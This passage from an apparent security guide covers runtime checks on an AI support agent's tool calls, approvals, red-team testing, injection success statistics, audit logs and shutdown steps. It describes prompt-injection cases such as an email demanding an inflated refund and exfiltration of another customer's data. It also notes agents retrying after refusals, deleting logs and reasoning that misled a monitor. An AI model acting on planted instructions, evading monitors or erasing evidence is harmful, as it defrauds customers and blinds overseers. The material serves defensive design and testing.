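An access graph shows only what the support agent could do. An action check is a program outside the model that examines each tool call just before it runs, then allows or blocks it. When the agent tries to send an email, for example, the check can compare the recipient and text with the records the agent has opened since the ticket arrived.

### From tool call to decision

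Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out what a system of this kind must do. AARM is an open specification, not a product, and Errico reports no tests of a working system. For the support agent, a check that follows it would work like this:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the check intercepts it before it reaches the tool.
2. The check collects the tool's name, the arguments and the identities involved: the customer, the service account and the particular agent.
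3. It adds the session history, which includes the original request, the earlier calls and their results, and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. If no label or rule covers some of the data, the check gives it the highest sensitivity level the company uses.
4. It compares all this with the company's rules and reaches one of five decisions.
5. It carries out the decision and writes a signed record of the call, the history, the rule that applied and the outcome.

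| Decision | What happens | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call runs unchanged | Looking up the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Deny | The call doesn't run | Looking up a different customer |
| Modify | The call runs with different arguments | A $450 refund for a $40 kettle becomes $40 |
| Step up | The call waits for a person | A $180 refund |
| Defer | The call waits for missing information | A refund while the order system is down and nobody can confirm the price |

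If the check changes a refund from $450 to $40, it should also notify the agent. Otherwise the agent may tell the customer that $450 is on its way.

AARM sets a time limit on deferred calls and denies them when time runs out. It recommends the same for calls that wait for a person. Later calls that need the result of a deferred call must also wait, while unrelated calls go ahead.

Some rules apply regardless of the history, such as one that blocks any command to delete a production database, whatever reason the agent gives. But history can also make a check more lenient. A company might normally forbid an agent to delete records, but allow it when a user has asked the agent to clean up that user's own test data.

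AARM also recommends measuring how far an agent has strayed from the original request. Software converts the request and the proposed action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

A large distance between the request and the action can lead to a refusal or a human review. Errico lets each company set the threshold. The measure suits an employee's assistant better than the support agent, because anyone can write to the support agent. If the kettle email asks for ten customers' records, looking them up closely matches the request, so the distance is small. The company should therefore compare the support agent's actions with the company's own description of the job.

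### Five calls on one ticket

Suppose the kettle email now contains a request for a $450 refund on a kettle that cost $40 and an instruction to send another customer's details to an outside address, and the model complies with both. The agent has the five tools it needs and the original $500 refund limit, but none of the tighter limits proposed since.

| Tool call | Permission list | History-aware rules |
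|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Allowed | Allowed, and the check marks the text as untrusted |
| Look up the sender | Allowed | Allowed, because the ticket belongs to this customer |
| Look up another customer | Allowed | Denied, because the ticket belongs to someone else |
| Refund $450 | Allowed, since it is under $500 | Changed to $40 or sent to a person, because the order shows a price of $40 |
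| Email the details to the outside address | Allowed | Denied, because only the sender may receive mail about this ticket |

The same email can be safe early in a session and unsafe later. Suppose the sender had asked about a gift from a relative, and a supervisor had approved a lookup of the relative's order. A reply to the sender could contain only the sender's details before the lookup, but could contain the relative's address afterwards, so the check should then block the reply or ask a person to read it.

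One of AARM's sample rules blocks email to any outside address once an agent has read personal data. This rule would stop nearly all of the support agent's replies, because the agent reads a customer's record on nearly every ticket and the customers all have outside addresses. The support agent needs a rule based on whose data an email contains and who will receive it.

### Fixed rules, information flow and a second model

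The refund rule compares two numbers and gives the same result every time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests rules of this kind, written as short Python programs that check a call's arguments and the state of the database. Besides preventing violations, these rules can help an agent complete more tasks, because one wrong change to a database may make the rest of a task impossible.

Models follow most rules without checks on their actions, but not reliably enough to make the checks unnecessary. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated business systems. On tasks that prohibited particular actions, arguments or changes, the agents broke at least one limit in 232 of 2,640 trials (8.8%).

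Commercial products offer fixed rules too. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* (2026), Arcjet's customers can restrict whom an agent emails, how much it refunds and which web addresses it fetches. The support agent needs almost exactly these limits.

An information-flow rule tracks where data came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE that enforces such rules. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. One of its rules reads:

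`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE's rule blocks an action if it sends something outside, untrusted text may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. The "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels spread from a source to anything that draws on it, so a summary of a secret file counts as secret, and so does an email that uses the summary. FORGE can apply the rule without detecting planted instructions or inferring the purpose of the model's action.

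Applied to the support agent, this rule has the same fault as AARM's sample rule, because a normal reply depends on both a stranger's email and a customer's record. A version for the support agent might read:

`Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, r), UsesRecordOf(a, c), c ≠ r.`

Here *r* is the recipient and *c* is any customer whose record may have influenced the email. The rule lets the agent tell customers about their own orders but not anyone else's.

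On AgentDojo, the benchmark where AgentWarden's shorter tool lists made hardly any difference, FORGE was about as secure as existing information-flow control and let the agent complete substantially more tasks. FORGE's formal guarantee depends on correct rules and accurate labels. If the customer database attaches the wrong name to a record, the check will give the wrong result every time.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) tests a related monitor. The monitor treats a file as if it may contain anything the agent read to write it, so a report built from raw invoices still counts as invoice data. It detected 89.2% of 120 cases in which an agent was about to break a rule. In a stricter setting, it blocked calls whenever it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. This reduced one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to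 5.0%, but slightly disrupted legitimate tasks.

Rules like these can't detect when an email promises a customer something the company won't deliver. A second model can check the email against the company's policy. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents that hadn't seen the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of threatening situations. Giving them the policy helped a great deal, and a separate model trained as a guard reduced the remaining violations by 44.3%, to a rate of 8.22%. Guard models without this training did worse. One let more violations through, and another blocked many legitimate requests.

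Blocking too much can do more harm than the attacks it prevents. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 test tasks. A classifier that looked for planted instructions cut the attack success rate to 7.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. A model that chose the relevant tools for each task before the agent started did better on both measures, at 6.5% and 69.7%. The support agent could likewise go without its customer lookup and refund tools on simple tickets, such as questions about opening hours, though it needs both for the kettle ticket.

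A second model can also review only the most important calls. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that reads the conversation before a booking, a refund, or any other call that would change something. If the model blocks the call, it sends the agent instructions for correcting it.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying partly on the agent's own model for security. It puts tags around outside text and adds security instructions to the context, which avoids the delay of calling a second model. It also restricts the agent's tools through the program's code, which is more dependable than written rules like those PocketOS gave its agent.

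For the support agent, fixed rules should decide which refunds and lookups it may make, and an information-flow rule should decide which emails it may send. A second model could read the emails that pass and refer doubtful ones to a person, but it shouldn't be able to approve a call that a rule has denied.

### Where to put the check

A check can run in the agent framework (the program around the model), in a gateway between the agent and its tools, on the network or in the operating system. The $450 refund looks different in each place:

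| Place | What the check sees of the refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The customer's email, the whole conversation and the $450 call | Actions by code that isn't connected to the check |
| Tool gateway | A $450 refund to customer 20417 | The original request, unless the framework passes it on, and tools that don't use the gateway |
| Network | A connection to the billing system, usually encrypted | Work that stays on one machine, such as deleting a local file |
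| Operating system | A process that opens a connection and sends some data | The purpose of the action, and agents on a supplier's machines |

Checks in the framework can use the most information but are hard to separate from the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents in their study ran file access controls at the same privilege level as input processing. An error in handling outside text could therefore affect the code meant to limit the damage.

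A gateway is easier to separate from the agent, which needs little modification because only the address of its tools changes. If the gateway stops working, tool calls fail instead of running unchecked. According to Errico, the framework should give the gateway the original request at the start of each session, since the gateway can't reliably infer it from the calls.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues for enforcing rules on the network. In its reference design, a small program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and handles all its outside requests. The sidecar sends clear-cut requests to fixed rules and others to a slower check that considers the context. It can also remove sensitive details from a message and let the rest through. Because the sidecar handles the request itself, it can inspect much more than an ordinary firewall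 can. In practice, it resembles a gateway that covers more than tools.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that every agent will eventually turn malicious, so their system, *ClawLess*, doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or use a connection, and ClawLess checks each of these requests. Its rules can change as the agent works. For example, an agent may start with access to both a sensitive file and an outgoing connection, but once it has read the file, it can no longer send anything. ClawLess also lets an agent use a password without reading it, and confines downloaded scripts to a sandbox that has no more rights than the agent.

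Lu and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or delay. Their rule about sensitive files would be too strict for the support agent, which would be unable to reply after looking up its first customer. A separate mail service could send the reply after making its own check.

Checks in the operating system have the fullest view of what happens on a machine, but that view is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports an early figure from Sysdig, which sells such checks: for each action in an agent's own log, about seven processes are visible in the kernel, the core of the operating system. AARM treats checks at this level as a backstop because they can block a forbidden address but can't judge whether a refund fits the support ticket.

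The system that receives a request can also check it. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a rule in the central interface of Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of machines. The rule lets agents change the number of running copies of an application but not reduce it to zero. It also covers requests made with a stolen token that never went through the gateway. The support agent's refund ceiling belongs in the billing system for the same reason. Podala Narasimha recommends combining several such layers, but has not measured how well they work together.

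A company that rents an agent from a supplier may control none of the four places in the table. AARM asks suppliers to provide a hook, which makes the supplier's system wait for the customer's decision before it runs a tool. Without a hook, the company can still check requests to the tools and databases it owns.

The support agent needs a gateway in front of its five tools and a limit in the billing system. The gateway should get the identity of each ticket's customer from the ticketing system. An operating-system check would add little, because the agent doesn't run code of its own. Such a check would matter much more for a programming agent like the one at PocketOS.

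These checks should hardly slow the agent down. Errico estimates that a simple rule takes less than a millisecond, while comparing embeddings may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The support agent makes five calls per ticket, so a delay of 100 milliseconds on every call would add half a second to each ticket.

### Thirty approvals a day

People are much slower. If refunds over $100 need approval and 15% of the 200 daily tickets qualify, staff face 30 approvals a day.

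Those 30 refunds total more than $3,000, over the $2,000 daily ceiling proposed earlier. The company could pay approved refunds with a one-time token in the supervisor's name. The ceiling would then still limit everything the agent pays on its own.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well people make such decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

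| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

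More information was clearly associated with better decisions, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Mistaken approvals are a bigger problem than the time reviews take, since 30 approvals at 33.2 seconds each would take about 17 minutes a day. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. If one large refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, staff who review 30 a day would see a fraudulent one about every 33 days, after nearly a thousand requests they were right to approve.

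Fisher compares this approval fatigue to an attack on logins in which thieves send so many confirmation requests to someone's phone that the person finally accepts one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds signs of fatigue among 290 incident reports about agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

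A long run of approvals doesn't necessarily mean that staff trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval can reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company shouldn't raise the $100 threshold just because supervisors always say yes. One interviewee in the study described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. So if a supervisor refuses the $450 refund, the check should block any further refund on that ticket until someone has looked into it.

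Fisher mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy. A person approves a plan once, and the agent can then act within it without asking each time. The head of customer support might approve this one:

- The order system shows that the customer bought the item within the past year.
- The warehouse has scanned the returned item.
- The refund is no more than the customer paid, and no more than $250.

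If 24 of the 30 daily refunds meet all three conditions, supervisors have six left to examine and can spend several minutes on each while still finishing in about half an hour. The conditions depend on the company's own records, so a customer can't meet them by writing a persuasive email. The software that checks the refund has to enforce the plan.

A careless plan can be worse than individual approvals, because one mistake applies to every refund it covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who decided case by case. In the initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task required) than case-by-case decisions did. When overreaching actions came up for approval, the rule writers approved 66.8% of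 them, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group. The two groups may not have seen the same mix of actions, so this second comparison doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless.

A head of customer support who knows the refund policy may write better rules than those participants. The company can find out by applying the plan to last year's tickets and looking at every refund the plan would have allowed but staff refused.

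### Posture management or a separate discipline

The disagreement over whether AISPM includes enforcement extends to action checks. Errico, who developed AARM at the compliance software company Vanta, treats runtime security for agents as a new category of system in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* similarly calls runtime governance "a different level of abstraction" from identity, infrastructure or application security. In the Alliance's wider plan for governing agents, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, AARM provides only the runtime enforcement.

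Zenity covers posture and runtime behaviour in one platform, according to Help Net Security's *Zenity advances context-aware security for AI agents*. Akeyless, which manages credentials, sells action checks as an identity product, according to Help Net Security's *Akeyless adds real-time enforcement for AI agents in production* (2026). Product directories also group these products differently. CybersecTools' *What is Agentic AI Security?* separates AI posture management from agent security, while Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026) puts 24 tools into a single category.

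The AISPM baseline should include the settings for any kind of action check. The daily scan should confirm that the check covers all five tools, that tool calls fail when the check is unavailable, and that the agent can't change its rules.

A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration instead of relying on the product's category. AARM includes a simple test in which a tester sets a rule that denies a call, has the agent make the call, and confirms that nothing happened and that the system recorded the refusal. For the support agent, someone should check in the billing system whether the refund went through. The buyer can then switch off the policy service and repeat the test.

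To assess AARM conformance, an AI interviewer asks each vendor for documents or screenshots, and a working group makes the final decision. Conformance is useful evidence that a product has the required functions, but it doesn't show how many harmful calls the product stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks. The buyer has to measure both on its own tickets. By the end of April 2026, only three of the 42 companies listed in the AARM registry had achieved conformance. Airia (2026) announced its own conformance in August.

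Action checks also need different staffing. A posture finding can often wait until the next morning, but a customer may be waiting for a refund that needs approval. Customer support supervisors should handle these requests, because they know the refund policy and are already working when customers write in. Security staff can write and test the information-flow rules and investigate unusual refusals.

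*The Security Autonomy Matrix* offers a simple way to record who decides what. It was designed for security teams' own agents, but a row for the support agent could look like this:

| Decision | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reads the sender's record and replies alone; refunds up to $100 alone, or up to $250 within the approved plan |
| Accountable person | Head of customer support |
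| Gate | A supervisor approves all other refunds |
| Residual risk | Wrong refunds that need no approval, up to $2,000 a day |
| Reevaluation trigger | A new tool, a new model or a change in the refund policy, and in any case 31 March 2027 |

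## Testing the controls, keeping records and stopping an agent

The support agent's losses stay under $2,000 a day only if the billing system blocks further refunds once the ceiling is reached. A posture scan can confirm that the ceiling is set, but it would give the same result if someone had applied the ceiling to an old account that the agent no longer uses. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's safeguards while all of them were on. A clean posture report shows that the settings match the baseline, but someone has to attack the agent to find out whether the controls stop anything.

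### Testing with harmless stand-ins

The testers should attack a full copy of the support agent, with the same model, instructions, tool versions and gateway rules as the live one. Every system the copy can reach should be a stand-in:

- a database of 40,000 invented customers
- a mail server that accepts messages and delivers none of them
- a billing system in test mode, which moves no money
- a web server that belongs to the company and records every request

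One invented customer gets a phone number that appears nowhere else, a type of marker that security staff call a canary. If that number turns up in an outgoing email or in the web server's records, the agent has leaked it, whatever the agent reports.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents in a similar way. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. A container stood in for the user's computer, so an agent could download and run a malicious program without harming a real machine.

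Before the first attack, someone should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic and its contractor believed their connection was closed but hadn't confirmed it. Companies increasingly use AI models as attackers too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises using them this way only where a model that strays from its task couldn't harm critical systems.

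A good model can hide a broken control. If it ignores every planted email, no forbidden call ever reaches the gateway, and the testers learn nothing about the gateway's rules. They should therefore also replace the model with a short script that makes the forbidden calls itself, as if an attacker had already fooled the model:

| What the script tries | Result if the control works |
|---|---|
| Look up someone other than the ticket's sender | The database returns no record |
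| Email the sender's details to an outside address | The mail server receives nothing |
| Fetch a web address that contains the marked phone number | The web server records no request |
| Pay 21 refunds of $100 on 21 tickets in one day | The billing system pays 20 and refuses the last |
| Pay a refund while the gateway's rules are unavailable | The billing system pays nothing |
| Use a copied token from another machine | Every system refuses it |

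The script makes the same calls each time, so a few runs are enough. Attacks on the model need many more runs, because the same email can fail on one run and work on the next. The testers should also run a day's worth of ordinary tickets, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass every test except the one with 21 refunds.

### Injection results and their conditions

The success rate of planted instructions depends heavily on who writes them. In January 2025 CAISI tested an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks against this model on some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks it had held back. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings,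 which CAISI hadn't designed them for. The model was the same throughout, so the 11% reflected weak attacks more than a strong defence.

CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Five kinds of attack succeeded 57% of the time on average. The attack that made the agent run a malicious script often worked, while the one that stole and deleted a user's largest files rarely did. The support agent's testers should likewise report wrong refunds and leaked records separately, because an average would not show which failure is occurring.

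In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against each model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack successfully. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A company that runs a cheap model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on the most robust ones.

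Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, has unusually detailed figures. Some come from the security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition and built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from such contests. Others come from attacks that a Gray Swan program refined against a fixed set of coding tasks, and still others come from Anthropic's own browser tests.

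| Model | Attack | Safeguards against injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Collected attacks, one try | Off | 0.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | Collected attacks, up to 15 tries | Off | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Collected attacks, up to 15 tries | Off | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Collected attacks, up to 15 tries | As in the public service | 9.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | Refined attacks on coding tasks | Off | 56.9% of attempts |
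| Fable 5.1 | Refined attacks on coding tasks | On | 12.8% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | Refined attacks on coding tasks | Off | 90.9% of attempts |
| Opus 5 | Refined attacks on coding tasks | On | 18.2% of attempts |
| Fable 5.1 | Attacks on web browsing, written against an older model | On | None of 1,100 attempts |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from another company. Between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded against most of the others when given 15 tries.

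Both results are for Opus 5 with its safeguards off, but one makes it look nearly safe and the other nearly defenceless. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained its attacking program on the 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. An earlier version of the program had beaten Opus 5 in only 2.7% of attempts on those scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and they risk detection with every attempt. The support agent's attackers have an easier task than most, because they can write in as often as they like and read the replies.

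Fable 5.1's coding result also shows why a company should test the service it actually buys. When a filter for cybersecurity topics flags a request, Anthropic's service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Although the filter is a safeguard, it increased the risk of a successful attack in the harder coding test. The service passed on about 64% of the requests in that test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

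Scores also move when the test changes. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 over 15 tries. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had updated the attacks and Anthropic had started including fallback models' answers.

OpenAI reports that its latest models score too well on the common tests for those tests to reveal much more. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that it trained to find new attacks instead. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13%. This figure can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tests.

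Customers can also try to manipulate the support agent over several messages. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks of this kind, made directly in conversation rather than through instructions hidden in other content. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a conversation. The models' ranking also changed, so a good score on single messages was a poor guide to how well a model resisted longer attacks. Some test tickets should include a customer who gets a refusal and tries again.

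### Repeated attempts and perfect scores

Suppose a planted email fools the support agent 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Fifty emails are only a quarter of the agent's daily tickets, and an attacker could spread them over several weeks.

Real attempts are not independent. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The reported rates are probably lower than predicted because some set-ups are vulnerable to almost any attack while others resist nearly all of them. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on 2% of set-ups and never on the rest, so repeating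 an attack on the same set-up doesn't change the result.

February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, taken by VentureBeat from the model's system card, show a similar pattern. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded.

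An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. The 64% figure shows why small rates matter, but the company should measure the success rate after 50 attempts directly if it can.

Controls that block every attack in a test may still fail in use. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at that rate the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

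A 1% success rate is still high for an agent that anyone can email. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so 300 clean trials can't rule out a serious risk. To get the upper bound for 50 attempts down to 5%, the testers would need about 2,900 trials without a successful attack.

Repeating the same few tests doesn't provide that evidence. In Anthropic's browser test, 1,100 failed attacks would suggest an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, but those attempts came from 110 scenarios with ten tries each. If the ten tries in a scenario nearly always have the same outcome, the test is closer to 110 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 2.7%.

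Either bound covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Repeating AgentDojo's original attacks, however many times, would not have uncovered the 81% rate. The company should keep running its old attacks, to catch controls that stop working, and add new ones written against the current set-up.

### What a log has to contain

To reconstruct a successful attack, staff need records made when the agent acted, because running the agent again may not show what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, notes that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

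For the customer who asked for $450 back on a $40 kettle, the log entry could look like this, with invented version numbers:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the authority | Customer 20417, through ticket 5123, with a token that expires after ten minutes |
| Which agent and version | The support agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and refund tool |
| What it read | The customer's email and the order record, with a hash of each |
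| The call and its arguments | Refund $450 to customer 20417 |
| The policy decision | Changed to $40 under version 6 of the refund rule |
| The result | The billing system paid $40, with its transaction number |

Investigators can use each line to answer a different question after an incident. They need the list of what the agent read to tell a planted instruction from a model error, and the rule's version to tell whether the gateway made a mistake or correctly applied a bad rule. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* also recommends collecting the list of tools the agent had at the time and tracing where its output went next. In the kettle case, tracing the output might turn up a copy of the customer's details in another agent's context.

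The company should log refused calls as well. One refused lookup may be a harmless mistake, but 40 in an hour probably mean someone is probing the agent.

A hash proves that a stored email is the one the agent read, but it can't restore a deleted email, so the company also has to keep the text, which contains personal data. The company can store the text separately, let only a few people open it, and delete it after a set period. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to reconcile how they keep evidence with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

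Records of a model's reasoning can also help investigators, but they can't replace the recorded calls, because the reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of an attack. An attacker who plants an instruction for the agent only has to add a line telling it to erase the evidence. An agent could also delete log files without being attacked, to free up disk space.

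The support agent's gateway should therefore write the log under the gateway's own account. Neither the agent's account nor any tool or credential the agent can use should be able to change or delete entries. Each new entry can also include a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person with full access could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system with different administrators.

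This method reveals changes to the log but not actions that were never logged. If a thief uses the refund tool's token directly, the request bypasses the gateway, which therefore doesn't record it. To catch this, software can compare refunds in the billing system with the log each night and report any that appear in only one. The same check works for emails sent through the mail server.

The log includes customers' emails, so it can contain planted instructions too. A company that uses a second model to read its logs should treat the logs as untrusted text and not let that model pay refunds or send mail. SC Media recommends sending the records to the monitoring system that security staff already use, because a separate system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches".

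### Stopping an agent, step by step

Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers with incidents, recommends that companies decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking their business, and what harm doing nothing could cause. If the support agent stops, 200 tickets a day go back to people, and customers wait longer. That is tolerable for a day or two, so a supervisor should be allowed to stop the agent on suspicion, even at night, without first finding someone from security.

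1. **Halt the runs.** The supervisor stops the flow of new tickets, and the gateway denies every call from runs in progress. Staff should pause the program instead of deleting it, because its memory may hold evidence.

2. **Revoke the tokens.** Staff disable the service account first, so that the agent can't get new tokens, and then withdraw the existing ones. The list has to include every credential the agent could have found, such as the supervisor's password on the shared drive.

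3. **Stop sub-agents and anything else the agent has set in motion.** The support agent has no sub-agents, but it may have emailed the IT department's agent or left messages waiting in a queue. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services.

4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the contexts of the affected runs, the settings and the tool versions before anyone repairs or rebuilds the system.

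5. **Reverse the changes.** The company can try to recover wrong refunds and restore altered records from a backup that the agent couldn't reach. It can't recall an email. If the agent has memory, staff also have to remove planted text from it, or the attack may start again after the repair.

6. **Notify those affected.** Customers need to know which of their details leaked and what they can do about it. Other companies need to know if the agent entered their systems or exposed their credentials.

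The order matters most in the first two steps, because a halted program with valid tokens can restart, and a thief who has copied the tokens doesn't need the program. Notification comes last in the list but shouldn't wait until every repair is complete. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft three days after Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens, and during those three days a thief could have used the credentials stored in Cloudflare's support cases.

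Revocation can be slower to take effect than an administrator expects. Many systems accept a signed token after checking only its signature and expiry date, without asking the server that issued it. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, points out that revocation may not reach tokens checked "offline" like this. If the support agent got a ten-minute token just before staff disabled its account, the billing system might keep accepting that token for nearly ten minutes.

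The harm possible in those ten minutes depends on the earlier limits. With its original rights, an agent that paid a $500 refund every six seconds would pay out $50,000. With the rolling ceiling, it could pay at most $2,000, and with a token for one kettle refund, at most $40.

Some of the work depends on suppliers. In September 2026, NIST and CISA finished their guidance on protecting tokens. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), cloud providers have to offer the necessary controls and protect the keys that sign tokens, while customers have to configure the controls and review permissions. Revoking access after a theft requires both the provider and the customer to act, so the company should know in advance whom to call at its mail provider.

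People may be too slow for the first step. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the same workshop warned that agent failures can unfold faster than responders can react. The gateway could therefore stop a single ticket automatically after three refused calls, and the whole agent after 20 in an hour. An attacker could use the second rule to shut down customer support by sending a batch of malicious emails. The company has to consider that risk when it sets the hourly limit, and compare the limit with the number of refusals on an ordinary day.

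### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, grouped into five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit the agent's access, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and hold drills.
- **Detect:** define what each agent may do, place canaries outside those limits, and attack the monitors to test them.
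- **Respond:** keep tamper-resistant logs, shut down affected runs and pause similar agents.
- **Recover:** rebuild from verified versions and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report:** inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, singles out unreleased systems "with reduced safeguards". NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. But a company that rents its model from a supplier cannot carry out some of the practices, such as preserving the model's weights.

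The agencies' central term, "control incident", also leaves out the attack that most threatens the support agent. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies count an attacker's planted instruction as an instruction, so the kettle email would not qualify. The PocketOS deletion probably would, since no attacker was involved and the agent had written safety rules. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, so a company can use the same steps for both and record the cause afterwards.

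NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, to cover AI. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a second part might cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The updated guide should suit the support agent better than the October practices do.

Ariel Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the practices neglect the organisations an agent breaks into. One of Parnes's complaints is that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity systems. The practices cover the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, all of which belong to the agent's operator. A victim may see only a successful login with a valid token, so its own login records are often the best evidence it has.

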